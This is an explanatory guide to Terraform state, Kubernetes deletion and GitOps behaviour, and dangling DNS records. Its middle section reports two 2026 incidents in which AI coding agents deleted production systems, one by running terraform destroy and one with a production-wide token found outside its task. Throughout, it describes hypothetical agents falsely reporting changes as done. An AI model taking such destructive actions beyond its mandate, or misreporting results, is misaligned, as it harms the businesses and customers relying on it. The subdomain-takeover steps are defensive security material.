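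Google Cloud uses plainer words in Infrastructure Manager, its service for running Terraform. Someone deleting a deployment there can choose `DELETE`, which deletes the resources, or `ABANDON`, which deletes only the service's record of them.

### Handing a production database to another team

Suppose the shop wants its production database run by a separate data team, which has its own Terraform configuration and state file. The database has to keep running without losing any orders. The web application finds the database through a parameter stored in AWS, and the shop's Terraform sets that parameter from the network address of `aws_db_instance.orders`.

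The right way is to edit the shop's configuration first. The engineer replaces the `orders` block with the `removed` block shown above, including `destroy = false`, and replaces the reference in the parameter's block with the database's current address as literal text. The plan should show that Terraform will stop managing the database without destroying it, with zero resources to add, change or destroy. After the apply, `terraform state list` should no longer list the database, and a query to AWS should show it still running under its old identifier.

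The data team then copies the old `orders` block into its own configuration and adds this:

```
import {
  to = aws_db_instance.orders
  id = "the-database-identifier"
}
```

The data team's plan should show one import and nothing to create or destroy. It may also show one change, because AWS doesn't return a database's password and Terraform will plan to set it. The team therefore needs the current password in its configuration, or the apply will change the password and lock the shop out.

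The shop should forget the database before the data team imports it. Between those two steps, neither team manages the database, but it runs as usual. If the data team imports it first, both state files bind to it. The shop's next apply could then undo a setting that the data team had changed, and Terraform would not detect the overlap because each run reads only one state file.

If the shop uses the same files for a separate test workspace, the `removed` block will also make Terraform forget the test database the next time someone runs apply there. Deleting the `removed` block before someone has applied it in every workspace is worse. In any workspace where it hasn't been applied, S still has a binding for the database but C no longer has a block for it, so Terraform will destroy that database.

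One wrong way to do the handover is to delete the `orders` block, because the database now belongs to someone else, without adding a `removed` block. The edit looks reasonable in Git and is only a few lines short of the correct one. Terraform reports an error about the parameter, and the engineer makes the configuration valid again by writing in the address. The plan now has one resource to destroy. If someone approves the plan without reading it, AWS deletes the production database and the data team has nothing to import. The orders survive only if the shop has a snapshot or another backup.

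Another wrong way is to run `terraform state rm aws_db_instance.orders` and leave the block in `main.tf`. At first this appears to work, because the database keeps running, the data team imports it, and the application still connects to it. A week later, a colleague enlarges the web server and runs apply. The database is still declared in `main.tf` but is no longer in the state, so Terraform plans to create a new one. AWS will accept the request, since `main.tf` doesn't give the database a fixed name. The plan also changes the web server and updates the parameter with the new database's address. Its summary reads 1 to add, 2 to change and 0 to destroy, so someone checking only for deletions would approve it.

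After that apply, the application connects to a database without any tables, and the shop stops taking orders. The real orders are still safe in the data team's database. To fix this, the engineer sets the parameter to the real database's address and deletes the `orders` block. Deleting the block is correct this time because the shop's state file now binds `orders` to the empty copy. The engineer should still check that the identifier in the plan isn't that of the data team's database before approving the destroy.

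## Two production deletions by agents, step by step

In February 2026, an AI agent ran `terraform destroy` to remove duplicate resources and instead deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses. In April, an agent working on a test copy of PocketOS, a service for car-rental firms, deleted the production database. Both founders published detailed accounts soon afterwards. In each case the command worked as documented, but on resources outside the task.

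### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, knows Terraform well enough to teach it. His Terraform configuration covered the whole course platform on AWS, including its database, its private network and its bastion host, the machine administrators use to reach that network. That evening he was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) explains that he added the new site to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate.

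The configuration (C) declared the course platform throughout. The table shows what happened to the state file (S) and the live resources (L). Grigorev doesn't describe S at every step, so some entries follow from Terraform's rules.

| Step | S on the new laptop | L |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first apply | Empty; the real state file is on the old computer | The platform |
| Interrupted apply | The duplicates created so far | The platform and some duplicates |
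| Clean-up through the AWS command line | The same bindings, some of them to duplicates that no longer exist | The platform and the remaining duplicates |
| Archive unpacked | The platform | No change |
| `terraform destroy` | Empty | Any remaining duplicates |
| Rebuilding, over the next day | The rebuilt platform | The rebuilt platform, with its data restored |

At about 10 p.m. Grigorev had Claude run a plan and then an apply. He had recently changed computers and assumed that his state file was in remote storage, but it was still on the old machine. Terraform therefore planned to create everything again. In Rootly's later interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled a plan of about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that doesn't ask for permission, so the apply started before he could react. He stopped it and asked why it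 was creating so much, and Claude explained that Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. The original platform was still running, but Terraform had already created part of a second copy.

He then told Claude to use the AWS command line to work out which resources were new and delete only those. In the interview he added that he had told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. These commands name each live resource by its identifier, so they don't depend on S. Claude could still have deleted the wrong resources if it mistook old ones for new, but the platform stayed up while the clean-up ran.

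Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, state file included, and copied it to the new one. He thought the clean-up had finished, and he pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, where the platform's state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates, and Grigorev didn't notice. The comparison didn't require unpacking the archive there, since `terraform show` can print a state file from any location. Nothing in the cloud had changed yet, but every Terraform command in that folder would now act on production.

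Some duplicates were still hard to delete. Claude said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it go ahead. In his timeline, he mentions an auto-approve command, which makes Terraform carry out its plan without waiting for confirmation. By about 11 p.m. the database, the network, the load balancers and the bastion host were gone. He found out when the course website stopped loading.

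### The inference that failed

Claude argued that Terraform should remove these resources because Terraform had created them. Terraform had created the duplicates, but without a `-target` option, `terraform destroy` takes its targets from S. Under the state file that the interrupted apply had written, the targets were the duplicates, and the command would have been a reasonable way to finish the job. Under the state file from the archive, the targets were the production platform, which Terraform had also created.

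The archived file predated the duplicates, so it had no bindings for them. The command deleted the platform that Grigorev wanted to keep, and it must have left running any duplicates that Claude hadn't already deleted.

This makes the mistake hard to catch by reading the agent's reasoning. Someone who checked the same reasoning before the archive arrived would have been right to approve it. The error was visible only in the state file or in the list of resources Terraform was about to destroy.

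### Recovery and retellings

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. AWS's event log listed the latest backup, but the console showed no snapshot to restore. He upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS support told him that the deletion request had also covered the snapshots. However, they found one on AWS's side that the console didn't show, and AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table, which held course answers, had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform.

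Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on how the destroy began. In the written one, Claude announces the command and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, Claude suggests it and he agrees. In both, the purpose was to remove duplicates. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes the destroy as preparation for setting everything up correctly. It also reports that the destroy wiped both websites, while Grigorev reports losing only the course platform.

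Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, gets the purpose right but gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because Terraform can't destroy production from an empty state file. Engineers normally fix a missing state file by restoring the real one, but here that allowed the destroy to delete production.

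The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. The entry is dated 7 March, more than a week after AWS restored the database, and its summary is labelled "AI generated".

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway divides a project into environments, such as production for real customers and staging for testing changes. Databases keep their files on volumes, which are disks that retain their contents when a program restarts.

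PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. This required an API token (a password for programs), which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a volume that held the production database. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

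This deletion involved no Terraform, so there was no state file to mix up. The misleading description was the label "staging", which applied to the agent's task. The request contained a token and a volume identifier but no environment, so the label couldn't limit what Railway deleted. The token didn't limit it either, because it gave access to everything in the account, as Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

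Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab establishes how the agent came to use that identifier. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment, and the API's delete command applies to the volume. One identifier might therefore have covered both staging and production. But according to a later Railway guide, *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, each environment has its own databases and volumes. If that was already true in April, the agent must have picked up the production volume's identifier.

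They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume, so the request deleted them too, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored that copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site. As with Grigorev's snapshot, the customer's console showed nothing to restore even though the provider still had a copy.

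Crane's first post is out of date about the data loss. By 27 April he had posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces that message. Abdelwahab states that the customer has "all their data" back, while Tom's Hardware says, a little more cautiously, "apparently in full". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. When Crane wrote his first post, he had been waiting roughly 30 hours for an answer from Railway, but his customers were already working again from the old backup.

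Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once the two men connected, about two days after the deletion. Leib also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, which would make one company responsible for both halves of the failure.

### The agent's "confession"

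After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In a reply that Crane published as a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

The agent's explanation isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. The model has only the conversation to go on, so when asked why it acted, it writes a plausible account based on that record. The log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. It would show the agent's assumption about staging only if the agent wrote it down before sending the request. That assumption is the most widely repeated detail of the incident, and the public evidence for it is this explanation.

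The explanation also fits Crane's accusation better than the rules. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history. The wording doesn't cover deleting a volume, though doing so clearly violates the rule's spirit.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised some caution because part of the story came from the chatbot. *Bad Vibes* (Alvim, 2026) went further, arguing that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. In a Hacker News discussion, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, one commenter objected that people also invent reasons after the fact. Others pointed out that many models write out some reasoning before they act, and that this reasoning stays in the conversation. It is better evidence than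 a later explanation because it comes before the action, but it may still leave out whatever produced the command.

In Grigorev's case, the "cleaner and simpler" message did come before the command. It is good evidence of what he knew when he let the destroy go ahead, but it can't prove why the model chose that command.

### Who was responsible

Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he had never fully tested. Tom's Hardware took a similar view, pointing to the wide permissions he had granted and comparing Claude to a junior administrator who wouldn't know what the second website meant. That comparison is weaker if Grigorev did tell Claude which resources were production, as he recalled in the interview.

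Grigorev defended Claude, but he also gave a good argument against it when he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows what that does. Claude did both, although it had unpacked the archive itself and so had the information in the conversation to see what the destroy would delete. Grigorev had missed the unpacking, but he was also at fault because he had turned off the permission prompts, handed over the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished, and agreed to the command. A correct check by either of them would have saved the platform.

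Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He argues that prompt instructions are only advice to the model, so the token system and the API have to enforce the limits. His critics reply that he gave the agent the means to do the damage. Alvim accuses him of shifting responsibility onto software, and The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questions why he kept the token in his code, though it also calls such powerful tokens a terrible idea. Crane answered in the Hacker News discussion that his team had followed Cursor's rules and thought it had protected its keys.

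Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment. A token limited to staging should have prevented this deletion. However, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

Railway accepted the request because of the token, but that does not explain why the agent made it. Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent had to search outside its task for a credential. The case for agent error is therefore stronger here than at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev had asked for a clean-up and let the destroy command run.

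Railway also argues in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that agents are more prone to this kind of mistake, because a person hesitates before a bad command while an agent moves on to the next tool. An incident eleven days before Crane's doesn't fit this argument well, though it may be true in general. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reports having two volumes attached to the same database and deleting the wrong one with the same `volumeDelete` request. The post describes this as the customer's own action and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended that period to API deletions, so a volume deleted because of a wrong identifier can be recovered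 within 48 hours, whether a person or an agent made the request.

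## Kubernetes manifests, stored objects and running pods

Terraform changes nothing until someone runs it, so the DataTalks.Club platform stayed down until its founder rebuilt it. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster, constantly compares what should be running with what is running and corrects any differences automatically. A program that an agent stops may be running again a few seconds later. Deleting a file may do nothing, or it may delete a production disk a few minutes later, depending on settings outside the file.

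Suppose the shop replaces its single web server with a cluster that runs three copies of the web application. The engineer describes them in a manifest, `web.yaml`:

```
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: web
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: web
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: shop/web:1.4
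```

### From the file to a running pod

Each copy runs in a pod, which is one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) on the same machine. When the engineer runs `kubectl apply -f web.yaml`, the command-line tool kubectl sends the manifest to the cluster's API server, which stores a Deployment object. People, tools and the cluster's own software read and change the cluster's records through this server. The Deployment controller then creates a ReplicaSet, an object that specifies three pods of one version, and the ReplicaSet controller creates three pod objects. A scheduler picks a machine for each pod, and a program on that machine starts the containers.

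Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to bring a room to the set temperature. The set temperature corresponds to the `spec` part of the stored object, which specifies three replicas. A separate `status` part holds what the controllers last reported.

In a plain cluster, controllers continuously compare the running pods with the stored object, but no controller reads `web.yaml`. If the engineer changes the file to five replicas and forgets to run apply, the cluster keeps three pods indefinitely, just as Terraform would leave a server at its old size.

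kubectl's success message also says nothing about the pods. In an example in Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a listing one second after creation shows 0 of 3 pods ready, and another at 18 seconds shows 3 of 3. In a later example, someone mistypes an image version as `1.161` instead of `1.16.1`. kubectl prints "image updated", but the new pod can't download the image, and the rollout gets stuck with the three old pods still running. An agent could report that the new version is live, and a look at the website would seem to confirm it, because the old version still answers. `kubectl rollout status` would show that the rollout hasn't finished.

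Kubernetes doesn't need a state file to connect the ReplicaSet with its pods, because the ReplicaSet finds them by their labels. Here the labels are `app: web` and a `pod-template-hash` that the Deployment controller adds. A handmade pod with both labels counts as one of its pods, whereas Terraform ignores a handmade server that matches its configuration. The Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet* gives an example in which someone makes two pods by hand with the labels of a three-replica ReplicaSet. If the ReplicaSet already has three pods, the controller terminates the extra two immediately. If the handmade pods come first, it adopts them and creates only one more, even though they run different programs from the one in the template. An agent that copied all the labels of one of the shop's pods, including the hash, onto a debugging pod would get a "created" message, find the pod terminating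 a second later and probably suspect a crash.

### Deleting pods, Deployments and files

The table shows what happens to the shop's three replicas if nothing else in the cluster reads the manifest files.

| Action | `web.yaml` | Stored Deployment | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one pod | – | – | A new pod replaces it |
| `kubectl delete deployment web` | – | deleted | Deleted soon afterwards |
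| The same with `--cascade=orphan` | – | deleted | Keep running |
| Delete `web.yaml` | deleted | – | Keep running |
| `kubectl scale deployment web --replicas=0` | – | now asks for zero | Deleted |

After an agent deletes one of the shop's pods, the ReplicaSet controller creates a replacement, as it does whatever ends a pod, including a machine failure. kubectl correctly reports the deletion, and looking up the old pod by name confirms it, but neither result means that the shop now runs one copy fewer. Changing a pod's labels also makes the controller create a replacement, but the old pod keeps running, so engineers do this to set a faulty pod aside for inspection.

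Deleting the Deployment also removes its pods, because Kubernetes records that the Deployment owns the ReplicaSet and the ReplicaSet owns the pods. By default, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the API server deletes the owner immediately and another controller cleans up the dependents in the background. An agent that lists the pods straight away may find all three and think the deletion failed. If it lists Deployments instead, it finds none and may report that the application has stopped while the pods are still shutting down. With `--cascade=foreground`, the Deployment stays visible until its dependents are gone, so its disappearance is better evidence that the application has stopped.

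The orphan option is the closest Kubernetes equivalent to forgetting a resource in Terraform. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* ends its example of an orphaning delete by listing the pods, which are still running. In Educative's *Operating ReplicaSets*, kubectl reports only that the ReplicaSet was "deleted" after an orphaning delete, as it would after an ordinary one. An agent that trusts this message could report the application gone while it is still serving customers. When someone orphans a Deployment's dependents, the ReplicaSet should survive and keep replacing its pods, so deleting them one by one wouldn't stop the application. Bringing the pods back under management is easier than in Terraform, because a new Deployment with the same selector can adopt them without an import.

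Deleting `web.yaml` has no effect on the cluster, even if someone then runs `kubectl apply` on the rest of the directory. kubectl works through the files it finds and doesn't look for objects whose files have disappeared. Terraform, by contrast, destroys a resource at the next apply if its block has been deleted. An agent used to Terraform could therefore delete the file, run apply without errors and wrongly report that the application is gone. `kubectl delete -f web.yaml` deletes the stored objects that the file describes but leaves the file in place. The Kubernetes documentation recommends this command because it states explicitly what to delete. But if the file stays in the directory, the next apply creates the Deployment again.

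The `--prune` option makes apply delete objects that no longer have a manifest. It is still an alpha feature in Kubernetes 1.37, although its original form dates from version 1.5. That form deletes objects that earlier applies created, that match the labels and types given in the command, and that have no manifest in the current directory. Running it on a subdirectory can therefore delete objects whose manifests are one folder up. If the shop's deployment script applies the whole repository with `--prune`, and an agent runs the same command on only the `web` folder to be careful, kubectl could delete the rest of the shop. An agent that then checked only the web application would see nothing wrong. A newer form, in alpha since version 1.27, keeps a membership list in the cluster.

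After the Deployment is scaled to zero, it still exists but has no pods. An agent that lists only pods could conclude that the application was removed or never installed. `web.yaml` also still contains `replicas: 3`, so the next apply starts three pods again, even if the engineer scaled down because the application was charging customers twice. If the file had no `replicas` line, the count would stay at zero.

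### Why a hand edit sometimes survives apply

kubectl decides what to change by comparing the manifest, the live object and a copy of the manifest as someone last applied it. That copy is in an annotation, a note attached to the live object. For a simple field such as `replicas` or `image`, the Kubernetes documentation gives these rules:

| In the manifest now | In the last-applied copy | What apply does |
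|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | Sets the live value to the manifest's value |
| no | yes | Clears the live value |
| no | no | Keeps the live value |

The Kubernetes documentation gives an example in which a manifest doesn't set a replica count. Someone scales the Deployment to two replicas by hand, then edits the manifest to use a newer image and delete `minReadySeconds`. The next apply updates the image and clears `minReadySeconds`, because that field is in the last-applied copy but no longer in the manifest. The two replicas remain, because the count is in neither. The annotation that holds the last-applied copy does part of the job of Terraform's state file, since it lets kubectl distinguish a line that someone removed from one that was never in the manifest.

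This can make an agent change a field it is trying to leave alone. Suppose the shop adds an autoscaler, a controller that changes the number of pods with the load, and the shop is now running ten pods. An agent deletes `replicas: 3` from `web.yaml` so that apply won't interfere. But the line remains in the last-applied annotation, so the next apply clears the live value, and the API server fills in the default of one. The shop drops to one pod until the autoscaler adds more. To let the autoscaler control the field safely, someone has to remove it from the annotation as well.

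kubectl apply merges some lists and replaces others. It matches the containers in a pod template by name, so a container that someone added by hand survives an apply. It replaces a container's list of arguments as a whole, so an argument added by hand is lost if the manifest has its own list.

When `kubectl apply` prints "unchanged", it means only that kubectl had no changes to send. If the manifest omits `replicas` and someone has scaled the Deployment to zero, kubectl can print "unchanged" while no pods are running. `kubectl diff` won't show this either, because it previews what apply would change. Both commands check only the fields in the file, so their results don't prove to an agent that the application is running as described.

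A newer method, server-side apply, moves this comparison into the API server, which records which tool manages each field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the server rejects a change to a field that another tool manages unless the client forces it. An agent can clear the error by adding `--force-conflicts`, but the command may then overwrite a value that another controller was managing.

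### GitOps with Argo CD and Flux

Argo CD and Flux are controllers that read manifests from a Git repository and apply them to the cluster, which Argo CD calls a sync. With either one installed, a change to a file can reach the pods without anyone running kubectl. Their defaults differ, as Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* and Flux's *Kustomization* show:

| Behaviour | Argo CD | Flux |
|---|---|---|
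| Applies new commits by itself | Off until someone turns on automated sync | On |
| Reverts changes to the live cluster | Off; the setting is `selfHeal` | On |
| Deletes objects whose manifests are gone | Off; the setting is `prune` | No default; the team must set `prune` to true or false |
| Time between checks | 2 to 3 minutes by default | Set by the team; 10 minutes in Flux's example |

Suppose version 1.4 of the web application breaks the checkout page, and an agent uses `kubectl set image` to go back to 1.3. The checkout works again, but Git still specifies 1.4. Flux restores the broken version at its next check, perhaps nine minutes after the agent has reported the problem solved. Argo CD with self-healing does so after about five seconds. With automated sync but no self-healing, Argo CD keeps the fix until the next commit. Even an unrelated commit can restore 1.4, because an automated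 sync normally applies every object in the application, as Argo CD's *Sync Options* explains.

A lasting fix therefore has to reach Git, whether or not the agent also changes the live cluster. Flux's `suspend` setting pauses its corrections, but also stops it from applying new commits. If someone resumes Flux without having corrected the file, Flux restores the broken version. Similarly, if an agent deletes the `web` Deployment with kubectl and confirms that it is gone, Flux recreates it at the next check.

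Continuous correction can also conflict with other controllers. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster where the manifest specified many more replicas than the autoscaler's minimum. At every check, Flux added pods to match the manifest, and the cluster added a machine to hold them. The autoscaler then removed the extra pods, and the cluster removed the machine. The cycle repeated until it became a serious incident. Teams could already avoid such conflicts by leaving `replicas` out of Git, but a new Deployment then started with a single pod until the autoscaler added more. Otherwise, they had to turn off correction for the whole group of manifests or exclude the entire Deployment.

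Flux can now ignore a single field, such as `replicas`, and correct the rest. But it then won't apply later Git changes to that field while another controller owns it. An agent could commit `replicas: 10`, see Flux report that it has applied the new revision, and wrongly conclude that ten pods are running. Flux can also report a revision as applied when the new pods don't start, unless the team has configured health checks.

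With pruning on, deleting a manifest deletes the live object. If an agent removes `web.yaml` from the repository as unused and someone merges the change, Flux deletes the Deployment and its pods. Moving the file to an `archive` folder that Flux doesn't read has the same effect. By default, Argo CD would leave the Deployment running and mark the application as out of sync. The merge looks the same in either case, so an agent has to check the `prune` setting to know whether the merge deleted the Deployment. Even with automatic pruning on, Argo CD won't remove an application's last remaining resources unless someone sets `allowEmpty`.

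Flux keeps these settings in a stored object called a Kustomization. If `prune` is true, deleting the Kustomization by default also deletes everything Flux applied through it. An agent that deletes the Kustomization only to stop Flux from reverting its fix could therefore delete the application too. Setting `deletionPolicy: Orphan` before deleting the Kustomization leaves the application running.

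### Volume claims and the disks behind them

Kubernetes can replace the web pods freely because they store nothing permanent. If the shop also keeps customers' uploaded photos on a disk, a pod gets that disk through a PersistentVolumeClaim, an object that requests storage of a certain size. Kubernetes binds the claim to a PersistentVolume, its record of one disk at AWS. Deleting the Deployment leaves the claim and the disk in place, so an agent that removes an application to save money may wrongly report that all the application's charges have stopped.

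A volume's reclaim policy determines what happens when someone deletes the claim. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, `Delete` removes both the volume object and the disk, including the photos on it. `Retain` keeps both and marks the volume as released. The deprecated `Recycle` policy wipes the files so the volume can be reused. When Kubernetes creates a disk to satisfy a claim, the volume takes its policy from a template called a storage class, where the default is `Delete`. The claim's manifest doesn't contain the policy, so an agent that reads only that file can't tell whether deleting the claim will destroy the photos. `kubectl get pv` lists each volume's policy, and Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* gives a one-line command for switching an existing volume to `Retain`.

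Deletion can also come much later than the command. If a pod is still using the claim, Kubernetes marks the claim as "Terminating" and waits. An agent might see that the photos still load and conclude that the deletion failed or did no harm. If an engineer scales the application to zero for maintenance a week later, the last pod stops and Kubernetes finishes deleting the claim. Under the `Delete` policy, this deletes the disk too. Anyone who notices the "Terminating" status can save the disk by switching the volume to `Retain` before the pods stop.

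Under `Retain`, an agent can make the opposite mistake. Asked to erase the photos, it deletes the claim and then the volume object, and both commands succeed. The disk stays at AWS with every photo on it until someone deletes it there. A missing volume object is good evidence that the disk is gone only under `Delete`, where recent versions of Kubernetes keep the object until the disk has been deleted.

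GitOps can make either outcome harder to notice. If someone deletes the claim by hand but its manifest is still in Git, Flux recreates the claim and Kubernetes normally gives it a new, empty disk. This happens even under `Retain`, because a released volume isn't available to a new claim. An agent that sees a claim with the right name and the status "Bound" could conclude that the photos are safe. With pruning on, a commit that deletes the manifests for the application and its claim can destroy the disk, even though nobody ran a delete command. Flux doesn't prune objects with the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/prune: disabled`. Argo CD has a `Delete=false` annotation that keeps an object, such as a claim, when someone deletes the whole application.

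Even a stored object can show the wrong size for a disk. To enlarge a disk, an engineer should edit the claim, and Kubernetes then resizes the disk if the storage class allows it. If an agent instead changes the volume object from 20 to 50 gigabytes and then edits the claim to match, Kubernetes assumes from the matching sizes that someone has already enlarged the disk by hand, and it does nothing. Both edits succeed and both objects specify 50 gigabytes, but the disk is still 20 gigabytes.

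## DNS records and the servers they name

Customers reach the shop by a name, such as `shop.example.com`, which is another description that can differ from the system it refers to. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical IP addresses that computers use to reach each other, and each entry in it is a DNS record. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an A record points a name to an IP address, while a CNAME record points a name to another name, which helps when a cloud service's addresses change.

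Suppose the shop still has its single web server, at the address 203.0.113.10. It keeps its records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service, and declares them in Terraform:

```
resource "aws_route53_record" "shop" {
  zone_id = "Z0123456789ABC"
  name    = "shop.example.com"
  type    = "A"
  ttl     = 3600
  records = ["203.0.113.10"]
}
```

The Terraform block describes the DNS record, and the record describes the server. Terraform treats the record as a live resource and binds the block to it in the state file. If a plan shows no changes, the record in Route 53 matches the block, but there may be nothing at 203.0.113.10. A DNS lookup can't show whether a server is there either. DNSAI's *Dangling DNS Records* points out that DNS holds no information about whether anything still runs behind a name.

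The DNS record's block gives the server's address as literal text. If it referred to `aws_instance.web.public_ip` instead, deleting the server's block would leave a broken reference, as deleting the database's block did. An agent that fixed the reference by pasting in the old address would keep a record that points to a deleted server.

### Deleting the record or the server

| Action | Terraform block for the record | Record in Route 53 | Server | What visitors eventually get |
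|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record's block without running apply | changes | – | – | The shop |
| Delete the record's block and run apply | changes | deleted | – | "No such name" |
| Delete the record in the AWS console | – | deleted | – | "No such name", until the next apply recreates the record |
| Delete the server in the AWS console | – | – | deleted | An error, or the site of whoever gets the address next |

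After someone deletes the record, the server keeps running and AWS keeps charging for it. Its scheduled jobs also continue, including any that charge customers' cards overnight. Anyone who knows the address can still connect, and attackers routinely scan ranges of addresses without using names. If the shop wanted the site offline because a page was leaking customers' details, the page is still leaking them. An agent that looks up the name, gets "no such name" and reports the site down has checked only the record, not the server.

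Deleting the server leaves its DNS record in place, pointing to nothing, which engineers call a dangling record. Demirkapi explains in *Secrets and Shadows* that DNS records aren't bound to their targets by default, so a record dangles from the moment AWS returns the server's address to the shared pool. AWS takes back an automatically assigned address when the server is deleted. An Elastic IP, which is a fixed address that a customer reserves, stays with the account until someone releases it. AWS charges for idle Elastic IPs, so an agent asked to cut costs may well release one months after the server was deleted.

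Infrastructure as code doesn't always prevent stale DNS records. Snyk's *Sub doMine* notes that some services can't be deleted immediately, which can leave DNS entries behind. If `main.tf` still declares the deleted server, the next apply builds a new one with a different address, while the record above keeps pointing to the old address.

### How someone else can take over the name

Whoever gets the released address or name next can put their own website behind the shop's record. This is a subdomain takeover. AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight* describes one that involves a storage bucket, AWS's container for files, which can also serve a simple website. Applied to the shop, it goes like this:

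1. The shop puts a summer sale page in a bucket called `sale.example.com` and adds a CNAME record that points this name to the bucket's address at AWS.
2. After the sale, an agent deletes the bucket but not the record. Visitors get an error saying that the bucket doesn't exist.
3. An attacker notices the error and creates a bucket with the same name in another AWS account. AWS allows this because the name is free again.
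4. Visitors to `sale.example.com` now see the attacker's pages.

The attacker hasn't broken into the shop's account or changed its DNS. According to *Danglegeddon* (2026), a report by the security company Silent Push, the attacker can also obtain a valid encryption certificate for the name and may be able to steal the shop's login cookies if they are set for the whole domain. Silent Push adds that a takeover isn't in itself an intrusion, since reaching internal systems depends on further mistakes by the victim. Some attackers have had modest aims. Hackaday reports that a group known as Hazy Hawk used the dangling records of at least 30 educational institutions and several government agencies to serve advertising spam.

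Not every deleted resource can be claimed this way. Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to create buckets whose names are reserved for their own account. But buckets without reserved names are still the default, existing buckets can't be converted, and Terraform files written earlier will keep creating unreserved ones until someone edits them.

AWS also lists EC2 instances, its ordinary virtual servers, among the resources that aren't subject to this tactic, because they have no names that other customers can claim. But other customers can receive an instance's IP address, so the shop's A record could still be at risk. Intruder, a security company, tested this in *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each*, published in November 2026. AWS assigns addresses at random, so Intruder requested and released them in bulk and compared each with the records of organisations that invite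 security testing. In 48 hours it checked 450,000 addresses, which it estimated to be under 1% of the pool, before AWS banned the account. It found 28 names it could take over, five of them belonging to the US Treasury, at a cost of about $3 each. Faisal (2026), in *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each*, reports that those five records have been fixed and that AWS has no plans to close the loophole.

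Silent Push's recent study of 12,527 domains found 85,254 dangling records, of which 16,544 were worth reviewing. The company automated the takeover of about 4,000 subdomains and judged about 5,000 safe because of the hosting providers' safeguards. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) recommends one such safeguard, which is to make customers prove that they control a domain by adding a one-time code to its DNS. Silent Push sells a product for finding dangling records, and it sampled organisations with programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, so its figures don't give a rate for the internet as a whole, but they do show that the problem is common among organisations that pay attention to security.

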